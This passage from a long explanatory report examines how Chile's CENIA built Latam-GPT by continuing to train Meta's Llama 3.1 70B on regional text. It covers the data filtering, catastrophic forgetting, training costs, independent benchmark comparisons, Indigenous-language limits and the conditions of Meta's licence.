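Reasonably careful tests have covered rare facts, domestic news sources and stereotypes about migrants, though the models tested are ageing. The best-known complaint, about ChatGPT's picture of a Chilean in a poncho, is still an anecdote. Nobody at the launch said how many pictures they had asked for or which version of ChatGPT drew them. SESGO does not help here because it tests choices between written answers, not images. LatamQA's results make Boric's example of the sieges of Calais and Chillán plausible, but it is also a single case.

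*Advancing Equitable AI* (Mora-Reyes, Drewyor and Reyes-Angulo, 2025) compared six models' answers to 54 questions with the answers of 12 Latin Americans. ChatGPT's answers were far more positive than the people's, on subjects that included corruption and colonisation. This finding seems to confirm the complaint and may well be true, but the test is weak. Twelve people are too few to represent Latin America, and the study's measure of "cultural expressiveness" gives higher scores for using regional keywords, which ChatGPT did more than the Latin Americans.

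National averages can also hide differences within a country. A study comparing AI models' performance in Chile and the United States found notable differences in how the models represented women, older people, religious people and those with less education, according to El Mostrador's *Sesgos en la inteligencia artificial* (2026). More text from Chile would not necessarily correct this, because people with little schooling have written very little of the text that CENIA's partner institutions hold.

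## How was Latam-GPT built from an American model?

Meta had trained Llama 3.1 70B on about 15 trillion tokens before CENIA added roughly 297 billion more. The new text makes up about 2 per cent of Latam-GPT's total training data, but it can still affect the model considerably because CENIA selected it and the model was trained on it last. It can also damage the model, and the project's engineers observed some damage.

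CENIA probably planned at first to train its own model from scratch. In 2025, Brookings described a model of around 50 billion parameters, and Meta never published Llama 3.1 in that size. By the time Florez spoke in Lima in 2026, he was advising "Reuse, do not re-train" on his slides.

### Where the text came from

The partners mainly contributed text that web crawlers had missed. Florez's slides list universities, national libraries and congresses as sources. Brookings's examples include court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia. According to *ILIA 2025*, CENIA aimed to collect 100 gigabytes and received more than 900 from its partners. That is consistent with García's count of 200 billion tokens, which would fill about 800 gigabytes.

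García put all the text the team collected, including web pages and what she called collaborative data, at 4.5 trillion tokens, so the partners supplied only about 4 per cent of it. The corpus CENIA used has about 297 billion tokens, so the team left out more than nine tenths of what it had collected.

CENIA has not published how much of the final corpus came from partners. If every partner token had passed the filters, the share would be about two thirds, but some must have been removed as duplicates or bad scans. Karmim and colleagues write only that "a significant portion" came directly from countries in the region. The share matters because Llama had probably already been trained on much of the public web text, whereas a parliamentary archive that nobody had crawled would be new to it. The slides also mention synthetic data (text written by a language model) but don't give an amount.

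The model card presents Latam-GPT as a model for Latin America and the Caribbean. It lists 20 countries, including Puerto Rico, a US territory, but not Haiti or the English-speaking Caribbean. In 2025 the team also hoped to include Python programs, because Soto thought that practice with logically structured languages improves a model's reasoning. The team hoped to include indigenous languages too. The card lists indigenous peoples among the subjects of the text, but it names only Spanish, Portuguese and English as supported languages.

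Copyright limited the text the team could use. Díaz, the lawyer who advises the project, says in *ILIA 2025* that the region's copyright laws contain few helpful exceptions, though Cuba's is among the better ones. One way to reduce the risk was to start from a database that others had already released under an open licence. For donated text, the team agreed terms with each contributor and removed or altered personal data so that readers could not identify individuals.

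### Choosing text with Llama's help

A team with trillions of tokens has to remove duplicates and offensive material, then choose which of the remaining texts to train on. Nobody can read a billion documents, so CENIA's engineers built software to grade them and trained it on grades from Llama models.

The LatamGPT team has published one product of this work, *RedPajama's High Quality Spanish subset*. To build it, the team had Llama 3.1 70B grade the educational quality of 550,000 samples from the Spanish part of RedPajama, an open collection of web pages. The team then trained a much smaller model to imitate those grades on a scale from 0 to 5, ran that model over the whole collection and kept documents that scored at least 2.5. The result is about 129 million documents and 1.2 trillion bytes, or close to 300 billion tokens at four characters per token. That is about as much as the entire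 Latam-GPT corpus, but CENIA has not said whether the corpus includes any of it.

Grading text for educational quality works well for encyclopedias and textbooks but probably much less well for slang. A forum where Chileans argue about football may score badly even though it contains the kind of language Digevo wants for its customer-service programs.

The other tool is Wayra, named after the Quechua word for wind. It estimates perplexity, a measure of how badly a text surprises a language model:

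perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th token based on the tokens before it. If the model gives each token in the text a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A standard legal notice has a low perplexity because its wording is predictable.

High perplexity is harder to interpret. A badly scanned page full of broken words scores high, but a clean page full of Mapuche names may too, because both contain tokens to which the model assigns low probability. An engineer who discards everything above a certain score will lose some of the text the project exists to collect.

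Wayra's main advantage is speed. It has 55 million parameters and was trained to reproduce the scores of a Llama model with one billion. *WayraPPL*, the paper presenting the tool, reports a correlation of 0.94 between the two models' rankings of texts, where 1 would mean the same order. Wayra can score 100 million documents in 0.94 days, compared with 10.3 days for the larger model. At that pace, the billion documents that the Data Observatory processed would take nine to ten days instead of more than three months. Wayra processes at most 512 tokens at a time, about a page, so it scores a long court ruling only on its opening unless someone first splits the ruling into pieces.

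The model card for LatamGPT's *Wayra Perplexity Estimator 55M* lists filtering and curriculum learning among its uses. Curriculum learning means ordering the training text by difficulty, usually from easy to hard. Florez's slides mention perplexity only in connection with this ordering. That would be safer for regional text than filtering, since it would move difficult pages to later in training instead of removing them. CENIA has not described what it did with Wayra's scores for the Latam-GPT corpus.

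### Two phases of continued pretraining

Continued pretraining uses the same next-token procedure as the original training, but the parameters start from Meta's values instead of random ones. The model therefore already has grammar, arithmetic and many facts.

CENIA split this stage into two phases. The first used 240 billion tokens of the "General Blend" (the term in Florez's slides), and the second used 60 billion tokens of high-quality text and questions with answers. The plan and its vocabulary closely match the chip company Nvidia's recipe in *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues, 2024), which was developed on a model with 15 billion parameters.

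Parmar's team started with a model that averaged 48.9 per cent across tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They trained copies of it on 300 billion further tokens and varied the mixture:

| Further training | Average score, % |
|---|---|
| None | 48.9 |
| The original mixture throughout | 51.5 |
| A mixture with questions and answers throughout | 53.4 |
| The original mixture, then questions and answers for the last 50 billion tokens | 54.3 |

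Better mixtures and a better learning rate later raised the score to 55.7. The questions seem to help because they give the model practice producing facts it has already stored. A Mexican textbook may mention the memela's home state in the middle of a paragraph about maize, whereas a question can be directly about the state. Parmar and colleagues suggest that saving unfamiliar material for the end also helps, because by then each adjustment is small and less likely to disrupt what the model has already learned.

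Their results are only a partial guide to Latam-GPT. Nearly all the text in their experiments came from the same sources as the model's original training, so the model was at little risk of forgetting what it had learned. CENIA could not do exactly the same, because Meta has not published Llama's training text, and in any case CENIA wanted its model to learn from new material. According to Florez's slides, continued pretraining raises scores on tests such as MMLU, a widely used exam in 57 subjects, by an average of 9 to 16 per cent. The lower figure matches the gain Parmar's team reported for their own model, but the slides show a loss for Latam-GPT.

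### Why faster learning erases more

The learning rate sets how far each adjustment goes. After a batch of text, the software updates every parameter like this:

new value = old value − learning rate × gradient

The gradient measures how quickly the error rises or falls as a parameter changes. With a higher learning rate, training on the same page of Chilean history changes the parameters more. But the model also uses these parameters for physics, so a change that helps with one subject may hurt the other.

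A model with a single parameter, w, is enough to show the effect. Suppose its error on physics is (w − 1)², and Meta's training left w at 1, where that error is zero. Its error on Chilean history is (w − 2)², which starts at 1. One adjustment using only Chilean history then gives these results:

| Learning rate | w afterwards | Error on Chilean history | Error on physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
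| 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Doubling the rate nearly doubles the gain in history, from 0.19 to 0.36, but it quadruples the damage to physics. Meta's training had already brought w to a point where the error on physics was lowest, so small changes to w do little damage, but the damage grows faster as w moves further away. In a real model the conflict is milder because many of the 70 billion parameters can change without affecting physics much, but the damage from thousands of adjustments adds up. Researchers call this loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

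A low rate avoids most of the damage but may teach the model almost nothing. The usual compromise is a moderate rate with replay, which means mixing in text of the kind the model learned from before. In the example, once w has reached 1.2, a page of physics pulls it back towards 1. If the two subjects get equal weight, training settles at 1.5, where the model is somewhat wrong about both. A large model can do better because replay also steers training towards combinations of parameters that work for both subjects.

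The Latam-GPT team tried replay with text on science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Florez's slides compare learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.000001, both with replay, to a rate of 0.0001, for which they don't mention replay. Another slide shows the planned schedule, with a "moderate" rate of 0.0000001 and a "higher" rate of 0.0000003, falling to zero by the end. These rates differ by up to a factor of 1,000 and may belong to different experiments. CENIA has not said which rate produced the published model.

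### Ten points on MMLU

According to Florez's slides, accuracy on MMLU fell from 73 to 63 per cent. With the correction for guessing that Grandury and colleagues use, it fell from 64 to about 51 per cent, a loss of roughly a fifth of the general knowledge that the exam measures.

Some of that loss may matter little to the region, since MMLU includes American history and law. But MMLU also tests chemistry, medicine and mathematics, which a school in Bogotá that wants a tutoring program needs as much as Colombian history. The team chose science text for replay, which suggests that it was worried about these subjects too.

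The slides present the fall as an example of what can go wrong. They omit the learning rate behind it and how many of the lost points replay recovered. The published model could therefore have lost more or less than ten points, and CENIA released it without an MMLU score.

Other teams that adapted Llama had similar trouble. Researchers at the Institute of Science Tokyo and a Japanese national institute built the Swallow models by training Llama further on Japanese. *Swallow LLM* reports that translation from English into Japanese improved by 4.9 points and arithmetic fell by only 0.8, but programming fell by 14. Programming had initially fallen by more than 20 points, and the researchers reduced the loss by having a language model rewrite the code examples in the training text. How well replay works therefore depends on the quality of the old material as well as the amount.

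*Latxa* (2024), which describes a family of Basque models based on Llama 2, used a peak learning rate of 0.0001, the highest in Florez's comparison, and mixed in half a million English documents to limit forgetting. Its training run was 10 billion tokens, a thirtieth of Latam-GPT's, and the same rate may do much more damage over a longer run.

### What did the training cost?

Engineers estimate the computing for a training run with a simple rule. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out the adjustments:

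operations = 6 × parameters × tokens
= 6 × 70 billion × 300 billion
= 1.26 × 10²³

Florez's slides give the same total as 126 million petaflops (a petaflop here is 10¹⁵ operations) and estimate that 128 of Nvidia's H200 chips would need six days for it. That is too optimistic, because each chip would have to sustain about 1,900 trillion operations a second, and its peak is about 989 trillion for the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use in training. Nvidia advertises a top speed of 1,979 trillion, but only for less precise 8-bit numbers or for a shortcut that skips zeros.

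In practice, training runs well below the chips' peak speed because they have to wait for one another. Training also needs several times as much memory as the weights alone, so no single chip can hold everything. In the arrangement on Florez's slides, eight chips in one machine each hold an eighth of the model and constantly exchange partial results, which they can do at 900 gigabytes a second. The speed between machines is only 50 to 100 gigabytes a second, so each group of eight works on its own share of the text and the groups combine their adjustments afterwards.

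About 40 per cent of the 16-bit peak is a reasonable assumption, close to what the Swallow project achieved. Fujii's *Training Llama 3.3 Swallow* reports that a model of the same size took 16 days and 6 hours to train on 314 billion tokens with 256 H100 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H200 but less memory. By the same rule, each chip performed about 367 trillion operations per second, or 37 per cent of the peak.

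| Assumption about speed | Days on 128 chips | Chip-hours | Price per chip-hour if the run cost 360,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six days, as on the slides | 6 | 18,400 | 19.50 dollars |
| 40% of the 16-bit peak | 29 | 88,500 | 4.10 dollars |
| Swallow's measured speed | 31 | 95,400 | 3.80 dollars |

The slides give a cost of 360,000 dollars. For a six-day run, that would be almost 20 dollars an hour for each chip, which is far too much. For a run of about four weeks, it would be around 4 dollars an hour, a plausible price for renting such a chip. The cost estimate is therefore probably right and the six-day figure probably wrong. *Omar U. Florez*, an earlier talk announcement from the Peruvian university UCSP, mentions a cluster of 256 chips. Using all of them would halve the time but require about the same number of chip-hours, so the cost would barely change.

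Training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens would have cost 1.2 million dollars, according to the same slides. That estimate seems to be half what it should be. Training from scratch would take 6.7 times as many operations as the continued run, so at the same price per operation it would cost 2.4 million dollars. On 128 chips it would also take more than six months, instead of the 39 days given in the slides.

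Even that comparison understates what CENIA got from Meta. A model trained on 2 trillion tokens would have had about an eighth of the text that went into Llama, and would probably have been weaker at almost everything outside the region's own subjects. To match Llama's 15 trillion or so tokens, CENIA would have needed over 50 times as much computing as its actual run used, which would have cost roughly 19 million dollars at the same rate. The project's first budget was 550,000 dollars, so it could only get a model of this size by starting from someone else's.

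The 360,000 dollars would cover one successful run. It does not include failed runs, trials of different learning rates, the filtering of a billion documents or salaries. One such run would have used about two thirds of the first budget, which makes the larger figure of nearly 3 million dollars in *ILIA 2025* more plausible as the full cost. The 250,000 dollars in cloud credit that Microsoft promised in October 2026 would pay for about 70 per cent of another run, but TeleSemana reports that CENIA will also use it for the model's operating needs.

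### Teaching the model to answer

Continued pretraining produces a model that continues text. If someone types "What is the capital of Peru?", the model may answer "Lima", but it may also add four more quiz questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. The team corrects this with supervised fine-tuning, which uses example requests paired with good answers to adjust the model's parameters until it tends to produce similar answers.

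The model card says that the examples for Latam-GPT covered following instructions, holding conversations and language tasks such as summarising. It does not say how many there were or who wrote them. The Swallow team, by comparison, lists its sets by name and size, and they total 761,000 examples, half of them about programming.

Florez's slides include a third stage, direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to train a model to favour the one that people or another model preferred. Developers often use it to make answers more helpful or to discourage harmful ones. Version 1.0 was probably released without this stage, because the card describes only the first two and the published file has "SFT", for supervised fine-tuning, in its name.

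Fine-tuning also teaches the model the hidden markers that separate a user's words from its own. The model card warns developers not to change the marker settings, because the model may stop in the wrong place. A discussion on the project's Hugging Face page in the weeks after the release describes a fault of this type, in which the model kept repeating the word "assistant" when someone used it through a programming interface.

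### What CENIA has not published

*ILIA 2025* promised that the corpus would be open to researchers, developers in the region, universities, public institutions and non-profit organisations. As of early December 2026, six months after the release, there is no sign that the corpus, the data catalogue or the technical report has appeared. In September, an entry in the OECD.AI Policy Navigator, a database of government AI projects, still described many of the project's resources as "intended to be openly available".

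Restrictions on sharing the texts may explain part of the delay, though this is a guess. A library can let CENIA train a model on its holdings without letting it distribute copies, and the team would have to check the terms for more than 75 institutions. These restrictions would not explain the missing technical report, which could describe the mixture of texts without reproducing them.

Outside researchers have the weights, Wayra, the graded Spanish web pages with the grading code, and the benchmark questions. They lack the corpus's breakdown by country and source, the learning rate, the amount of replay and the model from before fine-tuning. Without these, they cannot tell whether the model does poorly on questions about a country because text about that country was scarce, because a filter removed it, or because the learning rate was too low for the model to learn it. A national library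 that gave its archive for version 1.0 also cannot find out how much of it CENIA used.

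## Does Latam-GPT know the region better than its rivals?

Latam-GPT answers slightly more factual questions about Latin America correctly than Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, but is clearly worse at general reasoning and mathematics. On questions collected from people in the region, a newer Google model less than half its size beats it easily. CENIA had wanted Latam-GPT to outperform global models on regional knowledge, according to Context's *How Latam-GPT is building culturally relevant AI for the region*.

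The evidence comes from the tests that Araujo ran in June 2026. He is independent of Latam-GPT, but he co-wrote a 2021 paper with Soto and Mendoza, who both work on it, and says he admires its ambition. His results don't suggest that he favored the project.

### Four models and one correction

Araujo compared Latam-GPT with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The number before each "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. He argued that the fair comparison was with other instruction-following models of similar or smaller size, not with GPT-5. That is reasonable for judging CENIA's work, but it leaves out the strongest commercial models, which many people in the region would use instead.

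In the first version of his post, *Local Knowledge at a Price*, Araujo called the Llama in his tables the "base model" and concluded that CENIA's training had made it worse at general reasoning. He kept the reasoning scores in the revised post but explained that this Llama was the Instruct version, which Meta had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. CENIA started from the base version. Since Llama Instruct had Meta's fine-tuning and Latam-GPT had CENIA's training instead, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the regional text.

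| Test, in Spanish | Questions | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO (regional facts) | 104,847 | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque (regional questions from users) | 500 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX (academic subjects) | 11,759 | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 250 | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
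| EQ-Bench (understanding emotions) | 168 | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 2,742 | 51.2 | 50.4 | 21.0 | 52.0 |

Scores are percentages, except on EQ-Bench, which has its own scale from 0 to 100. Gemma's HeadQA score is below chance. Araujo got about the same result three times and attributed it to a fault in the test setup.

### How CHOCLO and Trueque work

CENIA made both regional tests. According to Florez's slides, the team started CHOCLO with popular entries related to Latin America in Wikidata, a free database that stores facts as links between entries. One link might connect the poet Gabriela Mistral to the town of Vicuña through the property "place of birth". Software can turn that link into the question "Where was Gabriela Mistral born?", with "Vicuña" as the reference answer. The questions cover food, plants and animals, geography, traditions and public figures.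 Florez puts the total at 200,000, about twice as many as in the public version that Araujo used.

This method produces a huge test with little effort, but some of the questions are probably flawed. For example, Wikidata may list only one of a dish's two accepted places of origin, and a model that gives the other would be marked wrong. Even a model that knew every right answer would therefore probably score somewhat below 100 per cent, and nobody knows how far below.

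For Trueque ("barter"), CENIA collected questions and answers from people over six months through Copuchat, a live chat for Latin American users. The team gathered and cleaned about 2,000 pairs, and the trial version contains 500 that people have reviewed. These questions are probably closer to what users want to know than CHOCLO's, though the people who found CENIA's chat site may not be typical of the region.

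On both tests, the models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Araujo had another model, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, decide whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer. If the reference is "Puebla" and a model replies "It comes from the state of Puebla, east of Mexico City", gpt-5.4-mini should accept it. Each model's score is the share of its answers that gpt-5.4-mini accepts. CENIA's own method for CHOCLO also measures shared words and closeness of meaning. Araujo left those measures out, so his scores work for comparing these four models but are not official results.

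### Two thousand answers, and thirteen

Latam-GPT's lead over Llama is 1.9 points on CHOCLO and 2.6 on Trueque. The smaller lead is much better evidence, because it amounts to about 2,000 extra right answers, while the larger one is only 13. A rough check is to treat the questions as a random sample of all those the team could have asked. The standard error then estimates how much the difference between two models would typically vary from one sample to another:

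standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' shares of correct answers, and n is the number of questions. Chance rarely produces a difference of more than two standard errors.

| Test | Latam-GPT compared with Llama Instruct, points | Difference in right answers | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO | +1.9 | about +2,000 | 0.2 |
| Trueque | +2.6 | +13 | 3.2 |
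| HeadQA | +0.8 | +21 | 1.4 |
| MMLU-ProX | −15.7 | about −1,840 | 0.6 |
| MGSM | −10.0 | −25 | 3.3 |

The CHOCLO lead is almost nine standard errors, and the Trueque lead is less than one. The formula slightly overstates the error, because both models answered the same questions and probably found many of the same ones hard. Even so, the 13-answer lead on Trueque would be convincing only if one model was right and the other wrong on no more than about 42 questions. Two models trained so differently probably split on more than that.

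Gemma leads Latam-GPT on Trueque by 64 answers, or about four standard errors, which is too large a gap to attribute to chance.

Araujo ran each model only once on each test, except for Gemma on HeadQA. A model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, but over 100,000 questions those differences nearly cancel out. On the 250 mathematics problems, a second run could change the score by a point or two, though probably not by ten.

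### Most of the lead was already in Llama

Araujo reads the CHOCLO result as a success for the regional corpus. Gemma and Qwen are newer and do better on most general tests, but they trail on CHOCLO. He argues that this is because their training data never included the relevant facts, and that reasoning cannot make up for the missing knowledge.

Most of Latam-GPT's lead seems to come instead from Llama itself. Even without CENIA's text, Llama Instruct, an American model from 2024, beats Gemma by 6.3 points and Qwen by 10.5. Those margins equal about three quarters of Latam-GPT's lead over Gemma and about 85 per cent of its lead over Qwen. The most likely reason is size, since a model with 70 billion parameters can store more rare facts than one with 31 or 27 billion. Mistral's larger models also did better than its small one on LatamQA.

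CENIA's training may account for the remaining two points, but they are not where the project would most want them:

| CHOCLO questions | Latam-GPT, % | Llama Instruct, % | Reduction in wrong answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 59.8 | 57.1 | 6.3 |
| Intermediate | 33.9 | 32.3 | 2.4 |
| Hard | 24.9 | 23.6 | 1.7 |

Latam-GPT gets about three quarters of the hard questions wrong, almost as many as Llama does. Its corpus should have helped most on these questions, because it includes text that web crawlers had missed. One possible reason is that rare facts appear too few times in the text for the model to learn them. Another is that the archives contain different facts from Wikidata, in which case CHOCLO would leave much of what the model learned untested.

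Part of the two-point difference may also come from guessing rather than knowledge. A wrong answer on CHOCLO lowers a model's score no more than "I don't know" does, so a model that guesses more readily will score higher. Meta may have trained Llama Instruct to guess less readily than Latam-GPT does. Araujo does not report how often each model declined to answer.

The team that built the model also wrote the test, CHOCLO. CENIA used questions with answers in the last phase of pretraining and has not published them, so outsiders cannot check whether any resemble CHOCLO's. The model's small lead is reassuring, because a model trained on the test's answers would probably be well ahead.

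### Could the judge be wrong?

Suppose gpt-5.4-mini rejects a share *a* of right answers and accepts a share *b* of wrong ones, and does so equally for every model. Then:

measured difference = true difference × (1 − a − b)

A judge that rejects 5 per cent of right answers and accepts 5 per cent of wrong ones from both models would shrink a true lead of 2.1 points to 1.9, but it could not put the weaker model ahead. The ranking could be wrong if the judge treats the models differently, for example by being more lenient with long answers. About 62 per cent of the answers from Latam-GPT and Llama are wrong, so Latam-GPT's CHOCLO lead would disappear if the judge accepted three more of every hundred wrong answers from Latam-GPT than from Llama.

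Research on Portuguese gives some reason to trust such judges. *Prosa* (2026), a test based on real chats with Brazilian users, produced the same ranking of models with three different judges, even though two were only half a point apart. In *P3B3* (2026), which measures whether models write European or Brazilian Portuguese, Google's Gemini 3 Flash agreed with human raters at least as well as they agreed with one another. Neither study tested gpt-5.4-mini on Latin American facts. Running a second judge on a few thousand of the CHOCLO answers could check inexpensively whether the two-point gap remains.

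### What did Latam-GPT lose?

On MMLU-ProX, a harder, multilingual benchmark based on MMLU, Gemma scores 37 points higher than Latam-GPT, a gap of more than 20 standard errors. Gemma also needs less than half the memory at the same numerical precision. A school that wants help with chemistry homework would have little reason to choose Latam-GPT.

Catastrophic forgetting is the likely cause, since the team itself saw a ten-point fall on MMLU at some stage of the work. Araujo notes that Llama 3.1 70B's MMLU score rose from 79.3 to 83.6 when Meta fine-tuned it to follow instructions. He reasons that CENIA's fine-tuning should also have helped a little, so the continued pretraining probably caused the 16-point deficit.

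Forgetting is likely, but two other explanations could account for part of the gap. Meta's fine-tuning may have trained Llama Instruct to work through hard problems step by step, which helps more on MMLU-ProX than on MMLU. Latam-GPT would then be behind partly because it never had this training. Latam-GPT may also have lost points for formatting. Araujo scored MMLU-ProX by exact match, where software looks for the final answer in an expected form, so a correct answer in a different form gets no credit.

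The HeadQA results fit these explanations fairly well. The test's scoring doesn't depend on how a model words its final answer, and Latam-GPT does as well as Llama on it. But its medical exam questions also depend more on remembered facts and less on calculation, so Latam-GPT may have kept its factual knowledge but lost some reasoning ability.

CENIA could settle most of this by releasing the version from before fine-tuning, which anyone could compare with Meta's base model. Another good test would be to give an unmodified copy of Llama the same fine-tuning as Latam-GPT. Any remaining difference between the two would come from the regional text and how CENIA trained on it.

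### No official scores yet

As of early December 2026, CENIA does not appear to have published benchmark results for the released model. Florez's slides include a chart comparing models with 20 billion to a trillion parameters on a "Latam-GPT Benchmark", but no explanation of the scoring. Karmim and colleagues have promised LatamQA results for Latam-GPT "soon".

There is no sign of a newer version either. The project's Hugging Face page shows that version 1.0 was last updated on 8 June. TeleSemana reported in October that CENIA wants to maintain and expand Latam-GPT and plans case studies with Microsoft in education, public services and health, but gave no date for the next release. Florez's list of future work includes a version that handles images as well as text.

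A public body considering Latam-GPT therefore has little evidence beyond Araujo's blog post. Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues (2026), in *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution*, argue that this is a general problem in Latin America, where institutions rely on sellers' claims because they have no tests of their own. They propose LatamBoard, a public site where anyone could run the same tests on DeepSeek, GPT and Latam-GPT, but their paper reports no scores. They think the main obstacle is that only a specialist can say what a correct answer is, and few specialists can also write the software and choose a representative sample. A test on Mexican health records, for example, would need a practising doctor, an engineer, a statistician and a developer.

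That kind of test would be more useful to a hospital than CHOCLO. The model card recommends evaluating Latam-GPT in the field where it will be used, and warns that its performance varies between countries and subjects. It doesn't say for which countries the model performs worse, and Araujo didn't break down his results by country. He also tested only in Spanish, so there are no scores for Portuguese, the language of the region's most populous country.

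### Indigenous languages

At the launch, Latin America Reports called Indigenous languages a central pillar of the project, starting with Mapudungun and Rapa Nui, the language of Easter Island. Inside Telecom's *LatAm GPT Brings AI Portuguese, Spanish to Latin America* described including them only as a plan. Brookings wrote that the training text included Quechua, Guaraní and Mapudungun, and Araujo also mentioned Indigenous languages in the corpus.

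The released model officially supports none of these languages, and its model card warns of "limited performance" in them. The accounts may all be accurate, since a corpus can contain some Quechua but not enough for the model to hold a conversation in it. But a Quechua speaker cannot yet rely on Latam-GPT, and nobody has published a test of how well it handles the language.

The best guide to the difficulty is an Inter-American Development Bank study of other models, *El desempeño de la inteligencia artificial en el uso de lenguas indígenas* (Lucas, Burgueño and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Microsoft's Phi-3 and Meta's Llama 3 to write articles, compose messages and summarise texts in seven Indigenous languages. Only 54 per cent of the replies appeared correct. Another 35 per cent were in the wrong language, and 11 per cent mixed languages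 or repeated words in a loop. The researchers then rated the models' expression, comprehension and cultural fit on a scale where Spanish counted as 10.

| Language | Speakers | Wikipedia articles | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quechua | 7.0 million | 24,000 | 3.72 |
| Nahuatl | 1.8 million | 4,000 | 3.42 |
| Guaraní | 6.5 million | 5,000 | 2.77 |
| Aymara | 1.9 million | 5,000 | 2.53 |
| K'iche' Maya | 1.1 million | no figure | 1.25 |
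| Catalan | 10.0 million | 764,000 | 8.58 |
| Basque | 750,000 | 448,000 | 6.92 |

Basque has about a ninth as many speakers as Quechua but nearly 19 times as many Wikipedia articles, and the models handle it far better. Lucas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between a language's presence on Wikipedia and the models' performance in it. Nahuatl's rating shows that the number of articles does not fully explain performance.

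The ratings are approximate. The researchers used machine translation to write the prompts, so some failures may come from garbled questions, especially in languages that translation software handles badly. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. Microsoft sponsored the study, though the results are not favorable to the industry.

The three commercial models did 55 per cent better than the two with open weights, one of which was Llama 3, the predecessor of the model on which CENIA built Latam-GPT. Latam-GPT therefore probably began with very little ability in these languages, and ordinary web text would have added almost nothing. Lucas and colleagues calculate that one web page in 125,000 is in Guaraní. At that rate, Latam-GPT's corpus would contain about 2.4 million tokens of Guaraní, or roughly 15 books by García's measure. A useful amount would have to come from schools,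 radio archives and speakers of the language.

CENIA is doing some of that work outside Latam-GPT. It has been developing a translator with Indigenous communities, beginning with Mapudungun and Rapa Nui, according to Lewis & Clark's *Scholar Helps Build a ChatGPT for Latin America*. The communities are meant to own the projects and design their own tools for teaching the languages to children. In Mexico, which has 68 Indigenous languages, the companies Monarca Lab and WideLabs are training a language model on some of them. Monarca Lab's founder, Jessica Peña, expects results in about a year, according to Semana's *Entrenan una inteligencia artificial para hablar lenguas indígenas* (2026).

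## How independent is a model built on Llama and run in American clouds?

CENIA could lose almost any one of its suppliers and still have a working Latam-GPT, because it and many others have copies of the finished weights. The loss of a supplier would be a bigger problem for the next version. The data and most of the people working on it come from the region, but CENIA would again need a base model from abroad and chips designed in the United States.

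### Meta's conditions

Everyone who uses Latam-GPT enters into a contract with Meta, because the model contains Llama. Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets them use, copy, change and redistribute Llama without paying, but it describes Llama as "proprietary" and sets conditions that also apply to models made from Llama.

Llama's license requires anyone who distributes a model made from Llama to display the words "Built with Llama" and begin the model's name with "Llama". The published weights are therefore named Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0, although Boric and the press called the model Latam-GPT.

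The best-known condition in the Llama 3.1 license hardly matters to the region. A company needs separate permission from Meta if it and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release in July 2024. That is more people than live in Latin America and the Caribbean. A company that has passed 700 million since the release doesn't need permission. Llama 2 had a similar clause, which Fortune (2023) described as a move to lock out rivals.

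Governments are more likely to run into the use policy. It forbids uses related to the military, espionage and nuclear industries, and to the operation of critical infrastructure, transport and heavy machinery. Read strictly, it rules out using the model in a navy, in Argentina's nuclear power stations or in the trucks at a Chilean copper mine. Governments in the region may agree with these restrictions, but Meta chose them and may be able to change them later. The licence incorporates the policy by linking to a page on Meta's website, and it is unclear whether a stricter version of that page would bind people who accepted the earlier one.

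Disputes go to California courts, under California law. If a Colombian newspaper sued Meta over CENIA's distribution of Latam-GPT, CENIA would have to cover Meta's losses. For a project with a first budget of $550,000, that liability could be more dangerous than anything in the use policy.

### Why a recall would be difficult

Meta cannot end the licence at will, but it may do so if a user breaks one of the conditions, and the user must then delete the model. The licence also ends automatically for anyone who sues Meta claiming that Llama or its output infringes their intellectual property. For example, a publisher in Buenos Aires that used Latam-GPT to sort its archive would lose the right to use the model on the day it sued Meta for training Llama on its books.

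US trade law could also limit who can use the model. The licence requires users to obey the trade laws that apply to them, so a new sanction could put someone in breach without any change to the licence. Latam-GPT's corpus includes text from Cuba, which is under a US embargo.

However, Meta would have to rely on users to delete the weights, which are ordinary files that run without contacting the company. The project's Hugging Face page, LatamGPT, showed 891 downloads in late July, and another user has posted a copy on the site. Meta could ask Hugging Face to remove both pages, but it could not delete copies on private machines. Each user also has their own licence, so a breach by CENIA would not obviously end anyone else's.

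A recall would work best against the users the project most wants, such as health ministries and universities. They probably could not ignore a letter from Meta's lawyers, whereas an anonymous hobbyist could. Meta seems unlikely to send many such letters. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, notes that almost nobody complies with the rule about displaying the model's name, and expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations of its newest licence.

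Llama's licence also prevents Latam-GPT from being open source AI in the strict sense, because it excludes some uses and some companies. CENIA could publish its unreleased corpus, training code and technical report, but the restrictions would remain unless it changed to a base model with a freer licence.

### After Llama

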